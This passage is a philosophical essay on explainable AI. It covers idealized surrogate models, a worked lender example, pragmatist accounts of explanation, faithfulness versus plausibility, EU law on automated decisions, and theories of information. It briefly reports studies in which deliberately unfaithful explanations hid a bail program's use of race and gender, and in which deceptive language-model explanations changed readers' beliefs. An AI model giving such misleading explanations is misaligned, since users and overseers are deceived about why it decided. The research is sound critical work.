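The simple gas law falsely assumes that molecules exert no forces on each other. We can test whether this matters to the explanation by adding terms for those forces, which are close to zero at low pressure. The more accurate equation supports the same explanation of the pressure as the simple law, so the explanation does not depend on the false assumption.

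The bat model is harder to reconcile with the requirement that explanations be true, because the chanciness of sexual reproduction does affect which habits spread through a real population. Fleisher says that biologists leave it out for exactly that reason. Someone who requires truth could reply that the model explains only why returning favours is an advantage, which chance does not affect. The requirement then stands, but the model explains less than it seemed to, since it no longer covers how the habit actually spread among bats.

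Part of the disagreement is about what people assert when they use an idealized model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, treats the London Underground map as an idealization because it deliberately distorts the paths of the tunnels. Kitcher called the same map exact when read by its own conventions. Similarly, if physicists all understand the zero in the gas law to mean "too small to matter", they may not be asserting anything false.

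The dispute makes less practical difference for surrogates than one might expect. Strevens would not accept a surrogate that is wrong about the difference-makers, and someone who follows Elgin probably could not call it true enough for a person who wants to know why the system decided as it did. On either view, we still need a way to check whether a particular surrogate is right about the difference-makers.

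### Separating idealization from deception

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the five-kilometre limit. Sullivan contrasts this model with the ideal gas law. Both contain deliberate falsehoods, so the Dutch model's flaw cannot simply be that it contained one.

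She proposes that researchers evaluate an explanation method by its purpose, the practice of idealization it belongs to, the ideals behind that practice, the rules that turn those ideals into a test, and the way users see the result. If any of these falls short, or if they do not fit together, the idealization fails. A method that passes a mathematical test can still fail if users take its output as a literal description of the system.

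Her working hypothesis is that explanation methods follow Strevens's practice, whose ideals are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers. She then considers three rules for testing a surrogate e against a black box b.

*Map* requires the surrogate e to give the same output as the system b for every input x, so that b(x) = e(x). Rudin thinks no useful surrogate can achieve this perfect agreement. Sullivan adds that even a surrogate that did might not give users the reasons for a decision, since *Map* sets no condition on which features the surrogate picks out.

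*Elimination* is closer to Strevens's own test. We take the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, remove any set Y of them from the black box's full input X, and check whether the output stays the same, b(X − Y) = b(X). We have to do this separately for each decision, and a surrogate may pass for some and fail for others.

*Prob* relaxes either rule by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold. That may be enough for an engineer looking for faults. It is less suitable for a loan applicant, who wants the actual reason for the refusal rather than the most probable one.

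Sullivan applies these rules to LIME and to SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input features. Both fail *map*. In a comparison she cites, the best explanation method agreed with the black box in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests *elimination* directly, but researchers have built systems whose most important feature does not appear in LIME's and SHAP's explanations, so she doubts that the methods satisfy it reliably. She concludes that both methods probably distort difference-makers as well as irrelevant detail. This conclusion assumes that Strevens's practice is the right standard for them, and she allows that another might suit them better.

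As one alternative, she suggests using several methods side by side, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each captures something the other misses. Researchers would then need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and nobody has a good one yet. Several explanations at once can also confuse users, so she thinks this approach may suit engineers auditing a system more than it suits the people the system makes decisions about.

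Sullivan also examines counterfactual explanations, which tell people what small change would have reversed a decision, such as that an applicant would have received the loan if her debts had been £2,000 lower. Defenders say that such statements cannot be false, because they come from running the system itself. Sullivan replies that somebody has to choose which of many statements to present, and the choice implies something about which features mattered most. A lender that aims to give the applicant useful advice will leave out everything she cannot change. If her gender made the biggest difference to the refusal, the statement about her debts may still be true, but she will misunderstand the decision if she takes her debts to be the reason for it. Sullivan accepts the omission only if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining the decision.

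To work as advice, the statement also has to be right about the world outside the system. Changing jobs might raise the applicant's income but reset her years with one employer. If the system counts both, advice that treats them as independent may not get her the loan, even though it describes the system's calculation correctly.

### Two surrogates for one lender

Suppose a lender's system decides on 1,000 applications. It refuses anyone with a fraud flag, and otherwise approves exactly those applicants whose debts are less than 40% of their income. Six hundred applicants are below 40%, but 50 of them have a fraud flag, so the system approves 550. None of the other 400 has a flag. By coincidence, the 600 applicants below 40% all own their homes, and the other 400 all rent.

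Surrogate A approves everyone whose debt ratio is below 40%, and Surrogate B approves everyone who owns a home. Both approve the same 600 people, so their outputs differ from the system's for the 50 flagged applicants and match it for the other 950. Any comparison of outputs on these applications will give A and B the same score.

To tell them apart, we need an intervention, which means setting one variable from outside and leaving the others unchanged. We can rerun the system with every debt ratio moved to the other side of 40%, or with every owner entered as a renter and vice versa. The table shows the number of cases in which each surrogate then agrees with the system.

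| Applications | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 950 | 950 |
| Debt ratios moved across 40% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Owners and renters swapped | 950 | 50 |

The system's decisions change when the debt ratios change and stay the same when home ownership changes. A predicts both results, and B predicts neither. A's perfect score in the second row is partly luck, because the system refuses the 50 flagged applicants because of their flags, while A predicts their refusal because their debts are now high.

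A is still partly false. If a flagged applicant asks why the system refused her, A implies only that it should have approved her. But the flag played no part for the 400 applicants with high debts, and leaving it out of their explanation does no more harm than leaving out the forces between molecules in a thin gas. Someone who follows Elgin might call A true enough for applicants without a flag, while someone who requires truth would restrict A to those applicants, which makes it true. Neither approach can make B acceptable, because home ownership did not decide any case. Rudin's warning about wrong explanations applies to A only if nobody tells the applicants about the flag.

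Both surrogates fail Sullivan's *map* rule, and both pass if the rule is relaxed to a 90% threshold. Only A passes *elimination*. A permits us to hide home ownership from the system, and doing so changes nothing. B also permits us to hide the debt ratio, but without it the system cannot distinguish between unflagged applicants.

B has the flaw that Rudin suspects in ProPublica's model. It uses a feature that is only correlated with the ones that matter. LIME is partly protected against this because it runs the original system on altered inputs. If it varied home ownership separately from debt, the results would show that home ownership made no difference. A surrogate fitted only to real applicants' records lacks this protection.

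The worse explanation can even match the system's outputs more often. Suppose we add the fraud flag to B, so that it approves only home owners without a flag. B now agrees with the system about all 1,000 applicants, while A still agrees about only 950. B gives the right reason for refusing the 50 flagged applicants, but the wrong reason for refusing the other 400, for whom A gives the right reason.

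Even if B agrees with the original system on all 1,000 of these applications, the two would differ on a renter with few debts. A surrogate that agreed with the system on every possible application would be right about how the decisions depend on the information in the form, but it might still reach them by different steps, for example by looking up the answer in an enormous table instead of dividing debts by income. A high rate of agreement therefore shows how well a surrogate predicts the system on applications like those in the test. It is evidence about the system's reasons only if the test includes applications for which the possible reasons would lead to different decisions, such as renters with few debts and owners with many.

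## The view that audience and purpose decide what must be right

Leaving out the fraud flag misled the applicants who had one but did not harm the rest. Whether an explanation may omit something, or even get it wrong, seems to depend on who is asking and why. Pragmatists about explanation include this dependence in their account of what makes an explanation good.

Pragmatism can mean two things here. The modest claim is that the audience's purpose determines which truths about a system an explanation must convey. A driver who wants to know what lies ahead does not need to be told how her navigation system compares routes, but whatever she is told must be true. The strong claim is that an explanation is good if it satisfies its audience. On that view, citing a traffic jam that does not exist would be a good explanation if it satisfied the driver.

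### Answers that fit the question

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, hold that whether one fact explains another depends on who is asking. Someone who asks why a car is red could be told that it reflects light with a wavelength of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, that someone painted it red, or that the dealer had no cars in other colours. All of these may be true, but the first suits a physics lesson and the last suits a conversation about an owner who usually prefers blue. A true answer can also explain nothing. If a bank tells a refused applicant only that its algorithm's output was "no", she has a reason for the refusal, but Besold and Uckelman compare it to a parent's "because I said so".

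In their view, an answer explains something to someone only if it is relevant to the purpose of her question and lets her act in a more informed way. It must also at least approximate the truth, though it need not be true. They defend this last condition with the history of science, much as Páez does. Successive models of the atom had more and more explanatory power, which would make no sense if a false model could explain nothing.

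It isn't clear how firmly Besold and Uckelman hold to the condition that an explanation must approximate the truth. Someone who believes that Thor makes thunder by banging his hammer can at least consider offering him a sacrifice, so the story may be relevant and may guide action. Under the condition, the story explains nothing, but they conclude only that it is not a very good explanation, and they set aside the question of how much truth is required.

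They are more definite about automated systems, whose explanations must communicate effectively, be accurate enough and truthful enough, and leave the user with the impression that her question has been answered. Satisfaction is necessary but not sufficient on this view, which rules out the strong claim. But it may be a mistake to make satisfaction necessary. An applicant who refuses to believe a faithful explanation is not satisfied, but that is not a defect in what the explanation tells her about the system.

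*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the car was avoiding a person, and a court wants to know which rules led to the decision so that it can work out who is responsible for the damage. None of them needs the others' answers. But if the car had swerved because of a faulty sensor, the explanation that it was avoiding a pedestrian would be incorrect for the passenger too, even if it reassured him.

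### What the audience has to be able to do

Nyrup and Robinson (2022) hold in *Explanatory pragmatism* that understanding something means being able to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. A man may say he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he may say he doesn't understand it, because his purpose is now to repair it. Nyrup and Robinson therefore call a system explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the relevant inferences about the system.

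The relevant purpose is the one that matters to the people discussing the explanation, who may not include its audience. A regulator might insist that loan applicants be able to detect discrimination, even if most applicants only want to know how to get a loan next time. So on this view an explanation can satisfy every applicant and still be inadequate.

Nyrup and Robinson test their account on a program that a military hospital in Beijing used to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness within a year. It was right for 88% of the patients in a validation set that included patients from another hospital. The program is a simple formula with nine inputs, such as the patient's age and the activity in certain areas of the brain, so it is easy to find out what it does.

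The formula probably explains enough for neuroscientists, because they can compare its inputs with earlier findings. A doctor considering the program for a hospital with a different kind of patient needs to know whether the same brain activity would predict recovery there. Depression, antidepressants and experience of meditation affect some of this activity, and nobody knows whether such differences would make the predictions less accurate. Another doctor may have a blood test result that conflicts with the program's prediction. To weigh the two, she needs to know whether they reflect the same biological process.

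The formula is equally true for all of these people. Their purposes determine how much else they need to know, much of it about the brain rather than the program. This is good support for the modest claim, and it also explains why people sometimes need less than one might expect. In another project that Nyrup and Robinson describe, clinicians used a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They did not ask what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment would be the same, but they did want to know what data the program used and how its makers had validated it.

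### Understanding as a set of abilities

Leue and colleagues adopt a related proposal from Speith and colleagues, who describe understanding in terms of abilities. The most basic is recognizing what an output means, for example that a hiring program has ranked an applicant tenth. Others are assessing whether the ranking is reasonable, predicting how the program will rank someone else, intervening to get a different result, and explaining how the program works. The most demanding is designing such a program. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess her ranking, whereas a developer who has to remove the discrimination needs to intervene on the program.

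An advantage of this approach is that researchers can test abilities, but the choice of test matters, because an explanation can help people predict a system's decisions without showing them how to change them. If we tell someone that the lender's system approves home owners and refuses renters, she will predict most of its decisions correctly. But if a renter with high debts acts on the same explanation and buys a home, the system will still refuse her.

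How much an explanation has to get right therefore depends partly on what its audience needs to be able to do. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use the example of a light switch. Someone who knows only that the switch turns on the lamp can operate it, while someone who also knows that the switch closes an electrical circuit can apply this knowledge to other circuits. A false explanation of the wiring would not stop the first person from using the lamp, but it could be dangerous to an electrician.

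Leue and colleagues weaken the proposal when they turn it into a formal condition. They count a person as understanding something if and only if she has "one or several" of the relevant abilities, which include comprehending how information is presented. A driver who can read the notice "Traffic ahead" has that ability, so by this condition alone she would understand the detour, even if the system is actually avoiding a toll. They exclude the false notice only by separately requiring correct information. To exclude it by abilities alone, they would have to require an ability that a false notice cannot give her, such as predicting which route the system would choose if the freeway were empty.

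### Astrology at the bedside

Nyrup and Robinson come closest to the strong claim when they consider an objection to their own view. Suppose a program predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives ask why. The relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. Nyrup and Robinson accept that an account of the stars' influence on the patient would then be a good explanation.

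Nyrup and Robinson deny that this makes every story acceptable. Coherence is rarely the only purpose, because relatives normally want a story that is also true, and astrology can't provide one. Giving them only a coherent story may also be paternalistic or manipulative, and medical ethics generally requires doctors to tell patients the truth. Nyrup and Robinson prefer to argue openly about which purposes should count instead of settling this by defining "explanation". They want to allow for the view, for instance, that a terminally ill patient's need for a meaningful story might sometimes come first.

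Someone who thinks explanations must be accurate could agree with all of this advice. They would say that the astrological account may have comforted the relatives but did not explain the prediction. The choice between these descriptions usually makes no practical difference, because on either one the astrological account is unacceptable wherever truth matters.

Nyrup and Robinson may not have to make this concession, however. Their definition depends on whether the audience can draw inferences about the thing to be explained, which here is the program's prediction. Any inferences the relatives draw about the program from the story about the stars are unlikely to be correct. The story also comforts them only while they believe it. If the doctor added that neither the illness nor the prediction had anything to do with the stars, they would probably ask their question again. Nyrup and Robinson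 compare misleading explanations to lies, which work only because people normally expect the truth. This suggests that accuracy is part of the purpose whenever someone sincerely asks why a system did something.

A later version of their framework is more explicit about accuracy. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) write that the quality of an explanation depends on both its faithfulness and its fit with the participants' goals, tools and contexts.

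### Whose purpose counts

The modest claim also has a difficulty, since the person who gives an explanation may not share the purposes of the person who receives it. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou compared the counterfactual explanations that several programs gave for a credit model's refusal of one applicant. The explanations varied widely, and someone could make any item in the application appear in the explanation by switching between programs.

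A bank that discriminates against a group can exploit the freedom to choose among true explanations. It might truthfully tell an applicant that she would have received the loan with twice her income, without mentioning her group. That explanation serves the bank's purposes, but an applicant who wants to know whether to challenge the refusal needs to hear about the discrimination. Goethals and colleagues contrast this case with engineers looking for faults in their own company's model. The engineers can benefit from several different explanations, because the people choosing the explanations and the people reading them want the same thing.

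Shared purposes are no protection if the audience's existing beliefs set the standard. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, define a good explanation as one that fits well with the recipient's mental model, his picture of how things work. Taken literally, this definition favours explanations that repeat what he already believes. But they also list unfaithfulness among the causes of harm, and give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. In an earlier version of the paper, Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow a program's bad advice because the explanation fits his mental model, even though the program itself does not.

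### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg object to testing faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, or by comparing explanations with the reasons people give for the same answer. Both procedures measure plausibility, because a person who does not know how a system works cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it.

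Gilpin and colleagues mention a case in which an explanation can be accurate but implausible. A program classifies medical images as showing cancer, and its explanation highlights the hospital's name printed on the image. No radiologist would accept this as a reason for the diagnosis. But if the program did rely on the name, the explanation is accurate and shows an engineer what is wrong with the program. An explanation that instead highlighted a suspicious patch of tissue would be more plausible but would hide the fault.

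Jacovi and Goldberg are particularly worried about a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending. If its explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on a reason that the program never used. They expect few methods to produce perfectly faithful explanations, and suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than requiring perfection.

Plausibility still has some value, because nobody will use an explanation that seems absurd or incomprehensible. *Evaluating Explainability* proposes assessing explanations of medical AI for consistency, plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness, separately and in that order. If the strong claim were right, there would be little reason to check the faithfulness of an explanation that had already proved plausible and useful to its audience.

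### Experiments with empty and false explanations

Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment as evidence that people are satisfied with "placebic" information, which has the form of an explanation but no content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had an experimenter approach 120 people at a university copying machine and ask to go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. If she said only that she had to make copies, which explains nothing, 93% agreed.

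When she had twenty pages, only 24% agreed whether or not she gave the empty reason, compared with 42% when she gave the real one. The experiment also measured whether people would do a small favour, not whether they thought they had been given an explanation. It shows that an empty explanation can affect behaviour when little is at stake, which is less than Gilpin and colleagues take from it.

Eiband and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a program that recommends food. They divided thirty people into groups that received no explanations, empty ones or real ones, then asked how much they trusted the program. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

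An explanation with false implications can do more harm than an empty one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a program for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched its outputs but used correlated features instead, like the surrogate that cited home ownership. In a study with 47 participants from a law school, these explanations made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the program as explanations that revealed its use of race and gender.

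This result shows what is wrong with the strong claim better than the experiments on empty reasons do. The law students' purpose was to judge whether a program was fit to use. The misleading explanations satisfied them but defeated that purpose, leading them to approve a program that most would have rejected had they known how it worked. In the copying machine experiment, a defender of the claim could still say that people who accepted an empty reason had all the explanation they wanted.

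Language models can write fluent explanations for almost any answer. Danry and colleagues (2025) collected 11,780 responses from 589 people to measure how much a language model's verdicts on news headlines changed their belief in those headlines. Verdicts with deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than verdicts with honest ones. They also did more to spread false beliefs than wrong verdicts with no explanation. People were less easily misled when an explanation was logically invalid.

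In another experiment from 2025, Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model, and recorded how often they adopted its answers. Adding explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. In both studies, the explanations gave reasons for believing a claim about the world and did not describe how the model had arrived at its answer. Participants could partly check these reasons against their own knowledge and for consistency. Someone who reads an explanation of a system's inner workings usually has less to check it against.

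### What European law asks for

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. She asked how the firm had reached this result. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to such a decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that means (case C-203/22).

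The court held that the firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to produce the result. A plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not meet this requirement, even if it satisfied her. The word "actually" also seems to rule out a stock explanation given to everyone the firm refuses, unless that explanation describes what the firm did in her case.

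The court also required the explanation to be concise and intelligible to the customer, so the firm cannot simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This leaves the firm some choice about what to mention, and that choice could mislead her, as the example of the discriminating bank shows. But the court said she must still be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and leaving out the item that mattered most would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

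The purpose of the right explains why the court demanded both accuracy and clarity. The customer is entitled to contest an automated decision, and she can do that effectively only if she knows how the firm made it. An explanation she could not understand would not help her, and a false one would lead her to contest the wrong thing. The judgment therefore supports the modest claim and counts against the strong one.

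Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right against organizations that use certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. If a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, it will probably have little practical effect before then.

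The article does not contain the phrase "actually applied" or any other express requirement of accuracy. Still, an organization that invents a role for its system has not explained the role the system played. The article requires only the "main elements", so it permits omissions, which fits the modest claim. But nothing in it suggests that satisfying the applicant is enough.

Neither right depends on the applicant being able to spot a false explanation herself. In the Austrian case, the firm argued that its methods were trade secrets. The court answered that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with the procedure behind it.

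## Whether information has to be true

An authority can check whether an explanation was right by comparing it with the procedure behind it. Bohlender and Köhl also require an explanation to carry information about the system, and they take information to be factive, meaning that it must be true. But most ways of explaining a system are often right, not always. If a notice on a driver's screen is sometimes wrong, it may carry no information about the system's reasons even when it is right.

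### A definition that demands certainty

Dretske gave the strict view its best-known form in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He holds that a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here P(X | Y) is the probability of X given Y, and k stands for background conditions, which Dretske explains as what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given its reading, the tank cannot be empty. The second half of the definition excludes anything that was certain before the signal arrived.

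Because of k, the same signal can carry more information for one person than for another. Dretske gives the example of a chess player who learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that it could have moved to only one other square, the signal also carries the information that the knight is there. For someone who doesn't know this, the signal carries only the information that the knight is not on the first square.

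The probability of 1 must also come from a lawful connection rather than from a coincidence like the fortune-teller's success. It was only a coincidence that the lender's applicants with low debts all owned their homes, so an explanation that depends only on an applicant's debts does not carry the information that she owns a home.

The definition makes information factive, meaning that it has to be true. If the gauge's reading leaves no chance of an empty tank, then there is fuel in the tank. Dretske holds that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

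### Why less than certainty seems too little

Requiring a probability of 1 is demanding, and Dretske defends the requirement partly by considering how information passes along a chain. He accepts what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a good copy of a good copy should still contain what was in the original.

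Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough for information, and a diagnosis program displays its reason for a result, which a physician passes on to a patient. Given the display, the probability that the program had that reason is 0.91. Given the physician's words, the probability that the display showed that reason is also 0.91. Both steps meet the threshold, but given the physician's words, the probability that the program had that reason may be only 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. The information then fails to reach the patient, even though it was preserved at each step. A lower threshold would only postpone the problem, since seven such steps could bring the probability down to 0.52. If every step has a probability of 1, the information is preserved over any number of steps.

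A threshold of 0.9 also causes a problem when we combine two facts. A signal might give a probability of 0.91 to an accident and 0.91 to a road closure, but less than 0.9 to both together. It would then carry each piece of information but not their combination, which Dretske finds unacceptable.

Dretske also asks where a threshold below 1 could be set. If we draw a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we can't know that it is red merely from what was in the bag. He sees no reason to suppose that we still have the information that it is red. Sebastián and Artiga don't share his view, but in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* they agree that any particular threshold below 1 would seem arbitrary.

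The example of the bag relies on a close connection between information and knowledge, which Dretske wants because he defines knowledge as belief produced by information. The other two arguments don't need this connection. They show that a fixed threshold below 1 would give information odd properties, whatever we use it for.

The usual objection is that hardly anything meets Dretske's standard. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián write that it is extremely difficult to find two natural states where one makes the other certain, even assuming some background conditions. Dretske answered that some possibilities do not count. A broken wire could make a doorbell ring with nobody there, but we can normally take the wiring for granted as part of the channel through which the information travels. This answer works less well for children who ring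 doorbells and run away, because they are too common for anyone to assume their absence.

### Dependence without probabilities

The philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed a different definition in 2006, which does not use probabilities, as Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) report in *Information Without Truth*. It says that x being F carries information about y being G if and only if x would not have been F had y not been G. Cohen and Meskin exclude facts that could not have been otherwise. Without this exclusion, every signal would carry information about every truth of arithmetic, because philosophers commonly count any claim about what would follow from an impossibility as true.

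This account is close to the everyday idea that a tree's rings would have been different had the tree been younger. It is also factive, meaning that a signal can carry the information that something happened only if it did happen. Suppose the screen shows an accident notice when there has been no accident. The claim that the notice would not have appeared without an accident is then false, so the notice does not carry the information that there was an accident.

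The definition can count a notice as carrying information when Dretske's would not. Suppose a hoaxer sometimes sends false accident messages to navigation systems but is asleep tonight. There has been a real accident, and without it the driver would have seen no notice. So tonight's notice carries information about the accident under this definition, even though notices of this kind are sometimes false. On Dretske's account, whether it does depends on whether the background conditions include the hoaxer being asleep.

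The definition can also be stricter than we might expect. Suppose the hoaxer is awake and about to send a false message when a real one arrives. Without the accident, the driver would have seen the same notice a minute later. The notice then carries no information about the accident, even though the accident caused it. The driver would have ended up with the same belief either way, much as she would with a stock notice shown at every detour. Someone who thinks the notice's actual cause is what matters will still see this as a mistake in the definition.

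### Shannon's measure

Bohlender and Köhl trace their notion of information to Claude Shannon, who published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948. Shannon wanted to know how efficiently a channel could reproduce at one end the messages selected at the other. His measure of information applies whether or not the messages are true.

Shannon measured the uncertainty about a source s by its entropy,

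H(s) = −Σ p(sᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ)

where p(sᵢ) is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The mutual information between the source and a receiver r is the amount by which signals reduce this uncertainty on average:

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once a signal has arrived.

Both quantities are averages over everything that might be sent, and they depend only on probabilities. We can calculate them without knowing what any message means or whether it is true. That is why the screen with eight mixed-up notices still carried three bits when every notice was false.

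Dretske points out that one can average amounts of information but not their content, such as the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He therefore takes from Shannon the idea that information requires dependence, but adds his own account of what a particular signal carries, and the requirement that information be true comes from that account. Bohlender and Köhl likewise cannot derive this requirement from Shannon's measure alone.

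### Whether a false statement is information

Dretske's claim is about natural signs and instruments. The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a separate claim about statements. He defines semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data, so a false sentence contains none.

He was reacting to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap's 1952 theory, in which a sentence is more informative the less likely it is to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one version, in which the amount of information in a sentence s is log₂(1/p(s)). A sentence with a probability of one in eight contains three bits, and one that is certain to be true contains none. But a contradiction has a probability of zero, so it contains an infinite amount. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this and said that a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

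Floridi avoids the result by measuring how far a sentence is from describing a situation exactly. He writes this distance as θ, which runs from −1 for a contradiction, through 0 for a perfect description, to 1 for a sentence that is always true. The sentence's degree of informativeness is 1 − θ², so contradictions and sentences that are always true both score zero.

He still has to distinguish being informative from being information. The encyclopedia gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. An estimate of 201 is false, but it is much more useful to her than the true statement that between 100 and 200 people will come. Other philosophers, who measure information by closeness to the whole truth, allow the false figure to count as information.

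Floridi develops Dretske's comparison of false information to a false duck, which is not a duck. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that "false" does not always work this way, since a false proposition is still a proposition and false testimony is still testimony. If someone at a card game wrongly tells you that your opponent has an ace, we would ordinarily say that you have received false information.

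Neither comparison can settle whether information has to be true, because each side can choose the expressions that suit it. Scarantino and Piccinini use "carrying nonnatural information", after Grice's non-natural meaning, to mean "representing", so what they call false information of this kind is what others call misrepresentation. The dispute matters little here, because everyone in it can agree that the remark about the ace had content and that its content was false.

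### Raising a probability

Scarantino and Piccinini's other argument is harder to treat as a difference over words. It concerns spots, smoke and doorbells, which Dretske had in mind too. They hold that a signal carries information about something by making it more probable. In symbols, a signal s that is F carries information about an object o's being G only if

P(o is G | s is F) > P(o is G | s is not F)

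Spots carry information about measles because patients with spots are more likely to have measles than patients without them. Some patients have spots because of mumps, but spots still carry information about measles as long as the correlation is reliable enough for people to count on it in future cases.

They think the strict view took hold because philosophers wanted to use information to explain knowledge. Cognitive scientists usually want to explain behaviour, and imperfect correlations are often enough for that. For example, an animal may run because it heard a sound that usually comes from predators. This explains its running even if the sound came from some other animal this time and the one that ran was mistaken.

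On this view, a signal can carry information about an event that never happened. Its proponents agree with Dretske that a doorbell can carry the information *that* there is a visitor only if there is one. But when children have rung and run away, the bell still carries information *about* there being a visitor, because the ringing makes a visitor more probable. It carries the information that there is probably a visitor, which may be true even when nobody is there. They add that Dretske claimed only that information *that* something is so must be true.

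Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, turns this idea into a full theory. He separates two questions that Dretske's definition combines: whether a signal changes the probability of something, and how probable that thing is after the signal arrives. A signal can raise a probability a great deal and still leave it low. It can also carry negative information about something by making it less probable.

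Scarantino measures the change by the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old,

log₂ [P(sᵢ | rⱼ) / P(sᵢ)]

where sᵢ is one possible state of the source and rⱼ one signal. Shannon's mutual information is the average of this quantity over all pairs of states and signals, so the measure extends his theory to single signals.

The probabilities depend on background data, which play the role of Dretske's k, though nobody needs to know them. An example Scarantino takes from the statistician I. J. Good shows how much these data can matter. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black crows and no other crows, the second has 1,000 black crows and one white one, and each has a million other birds. The first bird we see is a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in the second world as in the first, so seeing a black crow is evidence that *not*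 all crows are black.

Sebastián and Artiga count Brian Skyrms among those who explain representation through probabilities of this sort. His book *Signals* (2010) studies simple games in which one player sees the state of the world and sends signals to another who cannot see it. There too, a signal's content is how it changes the probabilities of the possible states.

Giving up certainty makes information very easy to come by. Artiga and Sebastián mention that activity in the light-sensitive cells of the eye makes it more probable that the sun is shining, but also that the person is awake and that the shops are open. An accident notice likewise makes it more probable that there is an ambulance on the freeway and that the driver will be late. Dretske also allows a signal to carry many pieces of information. For example, a signal that carries the information that a shape is square also carries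 the information that it is a rectangle. But a square must be a rectangle, whereas the shops may be shut even when the cells are active.

The theory also doesn't satisfy Dretske's xerox principle, that information about one thing is information about everything that thing indicates. For example, a "roadworks" notice makes a blocked freeway more probable, and a blocked freeway makes an accident more probable, but the notice may make an accident *less* probable because it points to another cause of the blockage. In a simple chain, where each step depends only on the one before, the information does get through, but it becomes weaker with every copy. This seems to be what happens when a physician passes on an explanation that is usually right.

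### A notice that is usually right

Suppose accidents cause 20% of a navigation system's reroutes. The system shows an "accident" notice after 90% of those reroutes and mistakenly shows one after 5% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 reroutes, accidents cause 200, and the notice follows 180 of them. It also follows 40 of the other 800. The driver therefore sees 220 notices, of which 180 are right. The probability that an accident caused the reroute, given the notice, is

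180 / 220 ≈ 0.82

Before the notice appeared, the probability was 0.2. On Scarantino's measure, the notice carries

log₂(0.82 / 0.2) ≈ 2.03 bits

about an accident's being the cause. A notice that was never wrong would carry log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.32 bits, so this one comes fairly close.

On Dretske's definition, the notice does not carry the information that an accident caused the reroute, because the probability that it is right is 0.82 and the definition requires 1. This holds for all 220 notices, including the 180 that are right. If engineers eliminated all the false notices, every remaining notice would carry the information, even if the system still failed to report 20 of the 200 accidents.

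Shannon's measure gives a third figure, 0.44 bits. The uncertainty about whether an accident caused a reroute averages 0.72 bits, and watching the screen reduces it by 0.44. This average reduction includes the evenings with no notice, most of which the driver would have guessed correctly anyway. It also includes the 40 false notices, which lower the figure but do not bring it to zero.

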